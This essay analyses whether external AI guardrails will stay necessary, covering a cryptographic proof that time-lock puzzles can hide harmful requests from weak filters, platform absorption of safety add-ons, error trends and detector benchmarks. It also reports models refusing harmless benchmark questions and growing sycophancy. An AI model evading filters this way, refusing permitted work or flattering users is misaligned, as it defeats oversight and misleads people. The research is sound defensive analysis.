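A time-lock puzzle is a message that is quick to seal but slow to open. In the standard version, opening it means squaring a number again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number n. If n is 33 and the starting number is 2, five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can use those factors to calculate the final 4 without doing all the squarings. When n is hundreds of digits long and the puzzle takes millions of squarings, this shortcut saves almost all the work, and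 cryptographers assume nobody can take it without knowing the factors.

The proof hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. It then constructs a model that finds the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and no one can tell the prompt from an ordinary one without solving it.

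A second theorem covers output filters, including those that run longer than the model. It applies when detecting the harm takes more computation than the filter can do, or is possible only once someone acts on the output. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They also note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

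Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system, which is broader than the theorems establish. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) are more careful in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch. For any model, the proof constructs a modified version that defeats weak input filters, but it doesn't show that a model already in use has this weakness. Ball and colleagues concede that the constructed model may be contrived, but argue that anyone filtering a model from outside needs a method that works whatever is inside it. This matters more for a model of unknown origin than for one from an established lab.

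Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. They rest on unproven assumptions, and such assumptions sometimes fail. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without saying which schemes were affected. The standard puzzle would fail if factoring n became easy. But cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles on a different problem, learning with errors, which may withstand even quantum computers.

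The theorems have little bearing on limits enforced in code. If the shop's code caps a customer's total refunds at $200, a hidden instruction can't make the shop pay out more than that, even if no one detects it.

They also don't rule out an input filter as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that such a filter may not help much, because making it trustworthy would be as hard as making the model trustworthy, and a deployer who had a trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. The second reason is incomplete, because two imperfect models can be safer together than either is alone if they fail on different cases. But a filter that powerful is expensive, and often the easiest one to obtain is another copy of the same model, which is likely to fail on the same cases.

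*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper, concludes that effective filtering needs access to the model's weights and about as much computation as the model itself. The proof shows that a much weaker filter can fail in the worst case, but not that a filter with these resources would succeed. If this conclusion is right, labs have an advantage over guardrail vendors, who can't inspect a model's weights unless the lab publishes or shares them.

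## The case from software history that platforms absorb add-on safety tools

On a third view, external safeguards stay necessary, but platform owners end up supplying them and the companies that sell them separately disappear. A platform is a product that other companies build on or sell through, such as Windows, an app store or a lab's model. Its owner can see which add-ons customers want, build its own versions and ship them to everyone at no extra charge. If this view is right, deployers will get most of their safeguards from a lab or cloud provider, and guardrail vendors will have at most a few years of good business.

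### Why a platform owner wants cheap add-ons

Economists call two products complements if each is worth more to a customer who has the other, as with a model and a filter for it. Suppose a shop would pay up to $100 a month for a support agent with a filter. If a vendor charges $30 for the filter, the lab that sells the model can charge at most $70. If the price of filters falls to $5, the lab can charge up to $95. The lab therefore gains when filters get cheaper, so it has a reason to give one away.

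A lab can also increase the total profit by supplying both products. Suppose 100 − P customers buy when the model and filter together cost P dollars, and neither costs anything to supply. If a separate vendor charges r for the filter, a lab that charges p for the model earns p(100 − p − r), which is highest at p = (100 − r)/2. The vendor faces the same problem, so both end up charging $33.33. About 33 customers buy, and each company earns $1,111. A lab that supplied both would charge $50 in total, sell to 50 customers and earn $2,500, compared with the $2,222 that the two companies earn together. Customers would also pay less, $50 instead of $66.67. Separate sellers set their prices too high because each ignores the sales the other loses when it raises its price.

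The lab can get this result without building the filter. If vendors compete until filters cost almost nothing, or if a good one is open source, the lab can charge $50 for the model alone and still earn $2,500. So the theory gives more reason to expect cheap filters than lab-built ones.

Bundling, which means selling products together for one price, gives the lab another reason to build its own filter. Suppose the shop values the model at $60 and the filter at $40, while a bank values them at $90 and $10. With separate prices, the lab can make at most $160, by selling the model to both for $60 and the filter to the shop for $40. If it sells the two as a bundle for $100, both customers buy and it makes $200. The bank now has a filter it barely wanted, and it will buy a vendor's filter only if the improvement is worth more to it than the vendor's price.

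Platform owners also have a reason not to absorb add-ons, since companies won't build for a platform whose owner is likely to take their market. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) cites field research on Intel, which tried to avoid competing with companies that made devices for its processors. Intel needed those companies to keep investing heavily in products that worked with its technology. It entered their markets mainly when it was dissatisfied with what they offered.

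### What happened when Amazon, Google and Apple entered

Zhu and Liu studied whether Amazon behaved the same way towards the independent sellers on its site. In June 2013 they recorded 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered. By April 2014 Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. At that pace, Amazon would start selling about one in six of the products within five years.

Unlike Intel, Amazon picked successful products. It was more likely to enter where sales were high and customer ratings were good, and less likely where sellers spent time answering customers' questions, which Zhu and Liu treated as a sign of how much effort the product needed. The odds of entry were about 10% lower for each additional answer per month.

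They compared each product Amazon had entered with a similar one it had left alone. The products Amazon entered had about the same prices, but their shipping was $1.84 cheaper and their sales were higher. Their original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have dropped the product, though over 40% of sellers had done so in both groups. These sellers also cut the total range of products they offered on Amazon by 24% relative to the others. The matching can't fully rule out that Amazon chose products whose sales were about to grow anyway.

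Developers can change their behavior before a platform owner enters their market. In *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, Wen and Zhu (2019) studied Android apps whose developers faced a growing threat of entry by Google. The developers innovated less on those apps, raised their prices, and shifted effort to new apps and ones that Google didn't threaten. If guardrail vendors reacted the same way, a deployer's filter could stagnate before the lab had a replacement ready.

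Apple enters its developers' markets so often that they have a name for it, Sherlocking, after Apple copied the features of a search app called Watson into its own product, Sherlock. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) examined 23 cases from 2016 to 2021, using similar Android apps as a comparison group for the nine months before and after each entry. 68% of the effects estimated for individual markets were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and apps did not leave the store at a significantly higher rate.

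That is less reassuring than it sounds. Some of the markets contained only a handful of apps, so the study could have missed real effects, and an app can stay in the store long after its developer has abandoned it. The effect on prices also depended on how Apple entered the market. When Apple released a separate app, the average price of competing apps rose by $0.15. When it built the feature into the operating system, the average rose by $1.17, mostly because free apps began to charge. Leyden suggests that developers had to set their apps apart more when every user already had Apple's version and couldn't remove it. Leyden's July 2026 revision changes the sample to 22 entries and counts 12 of them as built-in features, up from 9, so the gap between the two price increases may change.

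A platform owner's entry into a market sometimes helps the companies already there. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* examines 6,620 Android apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015 and estimates that Google's entry made major updates 9.6% more likely. Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023), in *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace*, found that Apple's new apps benefited outside developers, whereas Google's caused them to lose users. Together these studies support the claim that platform owners target successful add-ons, but not the stronger claim that their entry usually drives all other companies out.

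### How Windows took over exploit protection

None of those studies dealt with safety tools. A closer precedent is the Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit (EMET), a free tool that Microsoft released in 2009. Many attacks feed a program data that corrupts its memory and then make it run code the attacker chose. EMET made these attacks harder without anyone having to rewrite the program. When a protected program launched, EMET loaded extra code into it that could, for example, move parts of the program to unpredictable places in memory so that the attacker couldn't find them.

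Microsoft's *EMET* (2016) describes EMET as a stop-gap. New versions of Windows came out only every three or four years, which was too slow to respond to new attacks. EMET let Microsoft respond sooner and try out protections that later went into Windows. By 2016 Microsoft was updating Windows 10 much more often, and it announced that support for EMET would end on 31 July 2018. It added that attackers could find easy ways around EMET online, and that the tool interfered with Windows at such a low level that any update might cause slowdowns or crashes.

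CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, objected the same month. Dormann (2016), in *Windows 10 Cannot Protect Insecure Applications Like EMET Can*, pointed out that many of the new protections worked only if a program's maker had built the program to use them, while EMET could impose protections on programs whose makers hadn't. A Windows 7 computer with EMET therefore protected its applications better than a standard Windows 10 computer. Dormann noted that even Microsoft hadn't built all of Office 2010 to support randomised memory addresses. In an update, he acknowledged that Windows 10 could impose four of EMET's protections on individual programs, but an administrator had to calculate a setting for each program and enter it by hand.

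Microsoft had already partly conceded the point in February 2016, when its *Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit (EMET) version 5.5 is now available* (2016) recommended EMET for older programs while explaining that Windows 10 could make it unnecessary. The company declined to comment on Dormann's criticism, according to Redmondmag's *CERT Disputes Microsoft on Windows 10 Security Without EMET* (2016). The security vendor Sophos used Dormann's comparison of protections to promote its own product, adding a column for it in Sophos News' *Moving beyond EMET, Part 2* (2016).

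Nine months later Microsoft closed most of the gap. Microsoft's *Moving Beyond EMET II* (2017) says the company responded to customers' requests by adding a Windows 10 feature that included EMET's protections for older programs. Administrators could test a protection before enforcing it, and a conversion tool carried over their EMET settings. Microsoft said the feature achieved "parity" with EMET. Dormann had expected EMET to keep running after support ended in July 2018, but Redmondmag's *Windows ASLR Flaw Is Really a Feature* (2017) reported that it stopped working on Windows 10 well before then, with the update that introduced its replacement.

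That November, CERT/CC's *Windows 8 and later fail to properly randomize every application* (2017) warned that if an administrator used EMET or its replacement to turn on address randomisation for the whole computer, some programs still didn't get properly random addresses. Microsoft's *Clarifying the behavior of mandatory ASLR* (2017) called this a configuration issue, not a vulnerability, because it affected only programs that hadn't opted in to randomisation. But those were the programs people most needed EMET to protect.

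EMET is an example of a protection moving from an add-on into the platform over about eight years. The built-in version lagged behind the add-on at first, which left an outside vendor something extra to sell. EMET isn't an example of a platform driving out a vendor, because Microsoft owned the tool all along and never charged for it.

### Two AI tools that closed for other reasons

Two AI companies have also closed well-known detection tools, but neither closure is a clear case of absorption. On 31 January 2023 OpenAI released a free classifier for detecting AI-written text. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it detected 26% of AI-written texts in a deliberately difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If a teacher used it on 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, and got the same rates, it would correctly flag 52 essays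 and wrongly flag 72. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy, which also explains why no platform absorbed it.

Perspective API has lasted much longer. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to score online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. The free tool handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and its users included the *New York Times*. It will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area".

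On that account, newer technology overtook Perspective. Websites still need to moderate comments, but they can use a more general tool. However, the explanation comes from Perspective's owner. Because Perspective was free, its closure is also weak evidence of whether anyone would have paid for it. Perspective had weaknesses from the start, too. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did very poorly at detecting hate speech in realistic tests, though academic models did even worse.

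A review of 241 papers shows a risk of relying on a large company's free tool. Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users stay on the old version. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A website that blocked everything above a fixed score could have ended up with a much looser filter without changing anything. Jigsaw is not helping users move to another tool. A deployer who relies on a lab's built-in filter may face the same problems.

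### Antivirus, email filters and web firewalls

Three older kinds of security product have lasted longer. Their histories are well known but have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the Amazon and Apple studies.

Microsoft began selling consumer antivirus by subscription in 2006, replaced it with a free download in 2009, and built antivirus into Windows 8 in 2012, so most home users no longer had to buy any. Vendors such as Norton stayed in business partly by bundling antivirus with private browsing and identity-theft monitoring. Businesses still buy protection from companies such as CrowdStrike, although Microsoft sells a competing product. A business often has Windows laptops, Macs and Linux servers, and its security staff want to see what happened on all of them in one place.

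Email filtering split in the same way. People with a personal account get a spam filter from their email provider and rarely think about it. In 2007 Google paid $625 million for Postini, a company that filtered business email, and later moved Postini's customers to its own service. But many companies pay vendors such as Proofpoint to check mail that Google or Microsoft has already filtered, and in 2021 an investment firm agreed to buy Proofpoint for about $12.3 billion. One reason is fraud aimed at a particular company, such as a fake request from the finance director to pay a new supplier. Such an email contains no virus and may look like ordinary business to a filter that has no information about the company.

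A web application firewall inspects the requests that reach a website and blocks those that look like attacks, such as SQL injection. These firewalls have stayed useful even though the proper remedy is to fix the website's code, and programming tools have made SQL injection easier to avoid. Programmers kept introducing other flaws, and a firewall can block an attack while they write the fix. The payment card industry's security standard also kept up demand. From 2008 it let merchants choose between reviewing their code and installing a firewall, and since March 2025 it has required an automated tool that detects and blocks attacks on public websites. But supply has shifted toward platforms. Amazon's cloud business launched its own firewall in 2015, and companies that deliver web pages for other sites, such as Cloudflare, sell firewalls as part of that service.

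| Tool | What happened | Main suppliers now |
|---|---|---|
| EMET | Absorbed in 2017 | Windows |
| Consumer antivirus | Mostly absorbed from 2012 | Windows, plus vendors selling wider packages |
| Personal email filtering | Absorbed | Email providers |
| Business email filtering | Survived on top of a built-in filter | Email providers and vendors |
| Web application firewalls | Survived | Clouds, web delivery companies and vendors |
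| Perspective API | Overtaken, by its owner's account | General AI models and other classifiers |
| OpenAI's text classifier | Never accurate enough | No replacement from OpenAI when it closed |

### What kept the survivors in business

In these cases, platforms tended to absorb tools that protected only one platform. Microsoft could build EMET into Windows because EMET protected only Windows programs. It has less reason to protect a customer's Macs, and an AI lab has less reason to build safeguards for a rival's model. But Microsoft does sell protection for Macs, so a platform owner can cover rival platforms when the business is large enough. Wide coverage also doesn't help a tool that newer technology can replace, such as Perspective, which worked on any website.

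Settings that differ between customers protect a vendor from being replaced less than they seem to. EMET's users had customised it heavily, but Microsoft wrote a converter for their settings. It could not take over the work of deciding which protections each program needed. A vendor that only stores a shop's refund rules is therefore easier to replace than one that keeps working out with the shop what the rules should be. This fits Zhu and Liu's finding that Amazon avoided products that took sellers more effort.

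Protection remains necessary because attackers adapt, but it doesn't have to come from an outside vendor. Microsoft absorbed both EMET and consumer antivirus, although both faced attackers who adapted. A platform owner may have an advantage because it sees attacks on all of its customers. Outside vendors benefit mainly when attackers design their attacks to get past the built-in product because nearly everyone has it. A second product that works differently may then catch some of the attacks that get through.

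Audit requirements have a similar limit. The payment card standard gave merchants a reason to keep buying web protection, but they can meet it with a firewall from either a cloud company or an outside vendor. A rule would help outside vendors more if it required the safeguard to come from someone other than the platform's owner.

### How far seven cases can support a rule

With only seven cases, a pattern may be due to chance. Suppose a trait has nothing to do with survival and is present in each case with a probability of one half. It has a 1 in 128 chance of matching all seven outcomes, but someone who considers 50 such traits has a 32% chance of finding at least one that does. The outcomes are also debatable. Antivirus counts as absorbed if we go by what most home users run, but as a survivor if we go by whether vendors still have customers.

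The choice of cases is another problem, because people remember a platform owner killing a popular tool and forget add-ons that sold steadily for 20 years or failed before anyone had heard of them. Studies by Zhu and Liu and by Leyden avoid some of this by also counting products or markets where little happened, but they cover consumer goods and phone apps. Antitrust action has rarely offered a remedy to vendors hurt by a platform's entry, outside a few prominent cases, according to *Friends or foes?*.

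The reasons behind these cases are more useful for prediction than the number of cases. Microsoft needed EMET because Windows changed slowly. A lab can update the filters on a hosted model far faster than Microsoft could ship a new Windows, so an add-on whose main advantage is arriving first should stay useful for less time. But Windows ran on most of the world's desktop computers, while a deployer can choose among models from several labs and often uses more than one. A generic filter for a single lab's model is in much the same position as EMET was. A product that applies one company's rules across several labs' models is closer to business email filtering, where vendors still have customers even though every email provider includes a filter.

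## Which model errors shrink as capability rises

A check for honest mistakes is worth running only while the model still makes them. Early language models often broke a required format, invented facts, strayed from the document they were given, produced abusive text, or gave a different answer when asked the same question again. Developers built patches for all of these errors. Anthropic's engineers found that a new model made some parts of their harness unnecessary but left others useful, and the same has been true of these patches as models have improved.

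### Output that software cannot read

The shop's refund tool needs each request in a fixed format, usually JSON, which labels each value. If the model adds a friendly sentence or leaves out a bracket, the tool can't read the request. Developers used to reword prompts, use open-source tools, or ask again until the format was right. Asking again doesn't work well when failures are common. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had followed complex formats in less than 40% of tests. Even at 40% per try, five independent tries would all fail about 8% of the time.

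Constrained decoding solves the problem by limiting what the model can write. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. With constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens could come next without breaking the format. It discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

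p′(t) = p(t) / (total probability of all allowed tokens)

Suppose the model has just written the label for the refund amount, and it gives "about" a probability of 0.6, "45" 0.3 and "54" 0.1. The format requires a number, so the software discards "about". The probability of "45" becomes 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and that of "54" becomes 0.25. OpenAI's version converts the developer's format into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text, as McKay explains in *OpenAI Launches Structured Outputs, Slashes Prices for GPT-4o*. A grammar can describe nested data, such as a list of refunds that each contain a list of items.

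With this method, a new version of GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had also trained that version on complicated formats, which by itself brought the score to 93%. Training therefore produced most of the improvement, but reaching 100% required code outside the weights.

That guarantee is a clear case of absorption. Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, notes that tools such as jsonformer already offered it for models with published weights, because they could intervene in the choice of each token. Outside developers couldn't do this with OpenAI's hosted models, so only OpenAI could offer the full guarantee for those models.

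The constraint doesn't prevent wrong values. If the kettle cost $45, the tool in the example could read every request but would refund $54 a quarter of the time. The shop no longer needs software to repair badly formatted requests, but it still needs to check the refund against the price paid.

### Invented facts

A model that doesn't know a fact can admit it or guess. People call a fluent wrong guess a hallucination, and customers often can't spot one. The usual safeguard is to have the model look up the answer and then check the reply against what it found.

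The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm's November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

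Each rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined, so Astra didn't get 59% of all the questions wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%. Another answers 30 correctly, gets 14 wrong and declines 56. Its rate is only 14/70, or 20%, even though it gives more wrong answers than the first.

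The firm's results for Claude Fable 5.2 show the same effect. The model had the highest accuracy of any, 79%, and a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it got about 12% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. A year earlier, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39% and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of the questions wrong. The firm has since dropped questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger.

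The best models therefore invent far fewer facts than they used to, largely because they know more. But knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model better at handling questions it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably knows very little, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the firm's list, at 8%. Settings also affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium reasoning effort, compared with 11% at high effort in the October post.

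Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucination persists because of how tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of someone's birthday earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by saying it doesn't know. Labs tune their models to do well on such tests, so the models learn to guess. Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to an earlier stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text and can't always tell false statements from true ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already shown, in a simplified setting, that a model good at predicting text should hallucinate sometimes even under ideal conditions.

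Kalai and colleagues want to change how the most popular benchmarks award points, and they doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help. The penalty for wrong answers also has to be large enough. Artificial Analysis' net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. A shop may need a much higher threshold. If it gains $1 from a right answer and loses $50 from a wrong one, the model should answer only when it is more than 98% sure.

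Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, whose flagship model was still guessing on most of the questions it couldn't answer 14 months later. Google's low guessing rates suggest that a lab can train a strong model to decline such questions, so this error depends on the lab's priorities as well as on capability. Deployers should also be careful with labs' own figures, because OpenAI changed some of GPT-6 Astra's evaluation metrics after launch (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

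### Claims that the document does not support

A model given the shop's returns policy has less need to guess, but it may still add a condition that isn't in the policy. A grounding check looks for such additions. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a typical check. Its inputs are the proposed answer, a list of facts, and a threshold for how well a fact must support a statement to count as its source.

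Vectara sells a detector for unsupported claims and uses it to rank models. Vectara asks each model to summarise articles using only what they contain. The detector gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any summary below 0.5 as hallucinated. In November 2023, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed hallucination rates of 3.0% for GPT-4 and 5.1% for Llama 2 70B. One of Google's models at the time exceeded 27%, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI Models Ranked By Hallucinations*.

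By late 2025 the top models' scores were close together, so Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles, some of them much longer and more technical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's most capable model, was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other reasoning models were above 10%. The new rates aren't comparable with those from 2023, but the ranking shows that stronger reasoning didn't make a model stick more closely to its source, and models that know more may also have more to add to it.

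An automated detector's errors can also hide progress. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's own work, reports that both trained detectors and general-purpose models used as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 2% of a model's summaries are bad, the measured rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5%. If a new model halves the real rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to about 5.8%.

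In *Faithful by Design* (2026), human annotators found the same kind of error when they graded 51 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 meant fully faithful. The summaries averaged 2.73 for reporting statistics accurately but 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, the lowest score of the six categories. All three models regularly added claims that the annotators could not trace to the trial record.

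*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models stay within a supplied document, along with other factual skills. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 13 percentage points at recalling facts from memory and by 20 at finding them through search. But it did worse at staying within the document, scoring 69.0% compared with 74.2%. On the same test, GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, nearly 20 points below GPT-5. GPT-5.2 led that test in March 2026 with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Labs have released much stronger models since then, but these results give a deployer no reason to assume that the newer models are better at this task.

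### Toxic text

The 2020 paper *RealToxicityPrompts* gave language models the beginnings of sentences from the web and generated 25 continuations of each. GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of the beginnings, even when those beginnings were harmless. The usual safeguard was a filter that scored each output for toxicity and blocked any that scored above a threshold.

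That early figure can't be reliably compared with newer results, because the study used Jigsaw's Perspective API to decide what counted as toxic and Jigsaw has since changed the scoring. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat the measurement.

Labs have since trained their models to avoid such text, and few shops would now expect a leading model to insult a polite customer. If one abusive reply cost the shop $500, then by the value formula its filter would pay for itself only if the model produced more than about one such reply per 150,000 requests. A leading model may well produce fewer. The calculation is different for attacks, in which a user deliberately tries to get abusive text.

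### Different answers to the same question

A model that answers a question correctly for one customer may get it wrong for the next. One workaround is to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. Another is to retry when an answer fails a check, but that only works for errors the check can detect.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of inconsistency with 544 easy questions, many about pictures. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions that differ in details such as names, order or colours. The researchers asked every question six times.

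The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer a whole family correctly on all 16 tries, four for each version. The top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even occasional errors lower this score sharply. If a model answers a question correctly on five of six tries, four of those tries picked at random have only a one in three chance of all being correct.

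Both figures overstate the failure rate on ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had failed in mid-2026. People made mistakes too. The average person got 90.8% of the original versions right, even after the researchers had removed any question that more than one of four people missed.

The single-try figure gives p for a single reply. The 16-try figure shows how the failures are distributed, and so how far the shop can trust its own tests. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If all its failures fall on the same 3% of question families, it passes the 16-try test on 97% of families, and the shop can find the bad ones by testing and send those questions to a person. If the failures are random, it passes on 61%, and a question that worked in testing can still fail with a customer.

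Results on one wording are also a poor guide to results on others. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four versions.

Taking a majority vote over three answers fixes part of the problem, but triples the cost. If errors are independent, a model that is right five times out of six would be right about 93% of the time with voting. But across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and voting can't help with those.

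More reasoning can help models make fewer errors, but it helps much less on visual tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its score over 16 tries rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. A shop should therefore be more cautious about letting a model judge from a photo whether a kettle is cracked than about letting it calculate the refund. A staff member may be a good check on the photo judgment, since people did best on the visual questions and worst on those involving logic and rules.

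Consistency improves quickly with new models. Anthropic's score on the 16-try test rose from 49.7% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's rose from 83.4% with GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Safety filters or refusals caused some of the remaining failures. They stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 1.6% of tries, although every question was harmless, and lowered its 16-try score by 4.4 percentage points. The researchers found no such refusals with Google's or OpenAI's models.

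| Error | Usual patch | Earlier failure rate | Later failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | Retries, then constrained decoding | Over 60% (GPT-4, 2023 version) | 0% on OpenAI's tests (GPT-4o, 2024) |
| Invented facts | Search and fact checks | About 49% of questions (GPT-5, 2025) | About 12% of harder questions (Claude Fable 5.2, 2026) |
| Unsupported claims | Grounding check | 3.0% of summaries (GPT-4, 2023) | 3.3% for the best model on harder articles (late 2025) |
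| Toxic text | Output filter | About half of harmless prompts, at least once in 25 tries (2020) | No comparable figure |
| Inconsistent answers | Voting and retries | 16.6% of question families (GPT-6 Astra) | 7.6% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

### Safety scores that follow capability and ones that do not

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. They used principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, language and reasoning to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation.

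The researchers then ranked the models from most to least capable, and from safest to least safe on each safety measure. A correlation of 100% between two rankings means they are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and 0% means they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
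| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

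Scores on benchmarks that depend on knowledge rose with capability, but scores on most benchmarks of how a model tends to behave did not. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a stronger model might have been more likely to agree with a customer who insisted that a 45-day-old kettle qualified for a 30-day refund.

The results for calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, depended on the measure. The Brier score, which combines calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. This fits the hallucination results, in which models learned more facts without becoming equally good at recognising what they didn't know.

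The study is limited evidence about today's models because it covered systems such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now several generations old. A low correlation also shows only that general capability doesn't remove an error automatically, so the error may not be permanent. Google's low hallucination rates suggest that targeted training may reduce errors that capability alone doesn't.

In a rough check using Cheng and colleagues' results for 15 more recent models, staying within a document has a rank correlation of 28% with recalling facts from memory and only 4% with finding facts through search. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. A shop that upgrades to a model with better general scores should therefore repeat its own grounding tests before it switches off the grounding check.

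## Specialised detectors compared with general models as judges

A specialised detector is a model, usually a small one, trained only to flag harmful content or attacks. A deployer can instead ask a general-purpose model, called a general judge, whether a message is harmful and block the message if the answer is yes. If general judges are more accurate and improve with each release, deployers will still need a filter but may have no reason to buy a specialised one.

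### The first test

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares specialised detectors with general models on the BELLS benchmark. BELLS contains 990 direct requests, which are harmless, borderline or harmful, and more than 5,000 requests disguised with jailbreaks. Some of the disguised requests are harmless, so the benchmark can show whether a detector reacts to the harm or only to the disguise.

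The researchers chose five products: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard, LLM Guard and LangKit. They also gave six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a short instruction to classify each request as harmful or benign.

All six general models scored higher overall than all five products. Half of the score is for avoiding false alarms, and a quarter each is for catching direct and disguised requests, so a detector that never flagged anything would get 0.5. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926, and Prompt Guard lowest, at 0.646. Mistral Large, the weakest general model, scored 0.825, only slightly above NeMo, the best product, at 0.820.

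Some products failed on the most obvious cases. LLM Guard caught about 80% of disguised harmful requests but less than 1% of direct ones. (The paper's summary table appears to have its two detection columns swapped, judging by the paper's breakdown by type of harm.) Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that such products detect patterns typical of known attacks but are poor at recognising harm itself. Echoing Sutton's essay, they argued that good detection depends mainly on the underlying model's general ability.

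The results support a narrower claim, and the researchers limit their findings to the five products. Prompt Guard and LLM Guard's detector are designed to detect attacks, so they were not meant to catch direct questions about weapons. NeMo, the best "specialised" product, was an older general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt.

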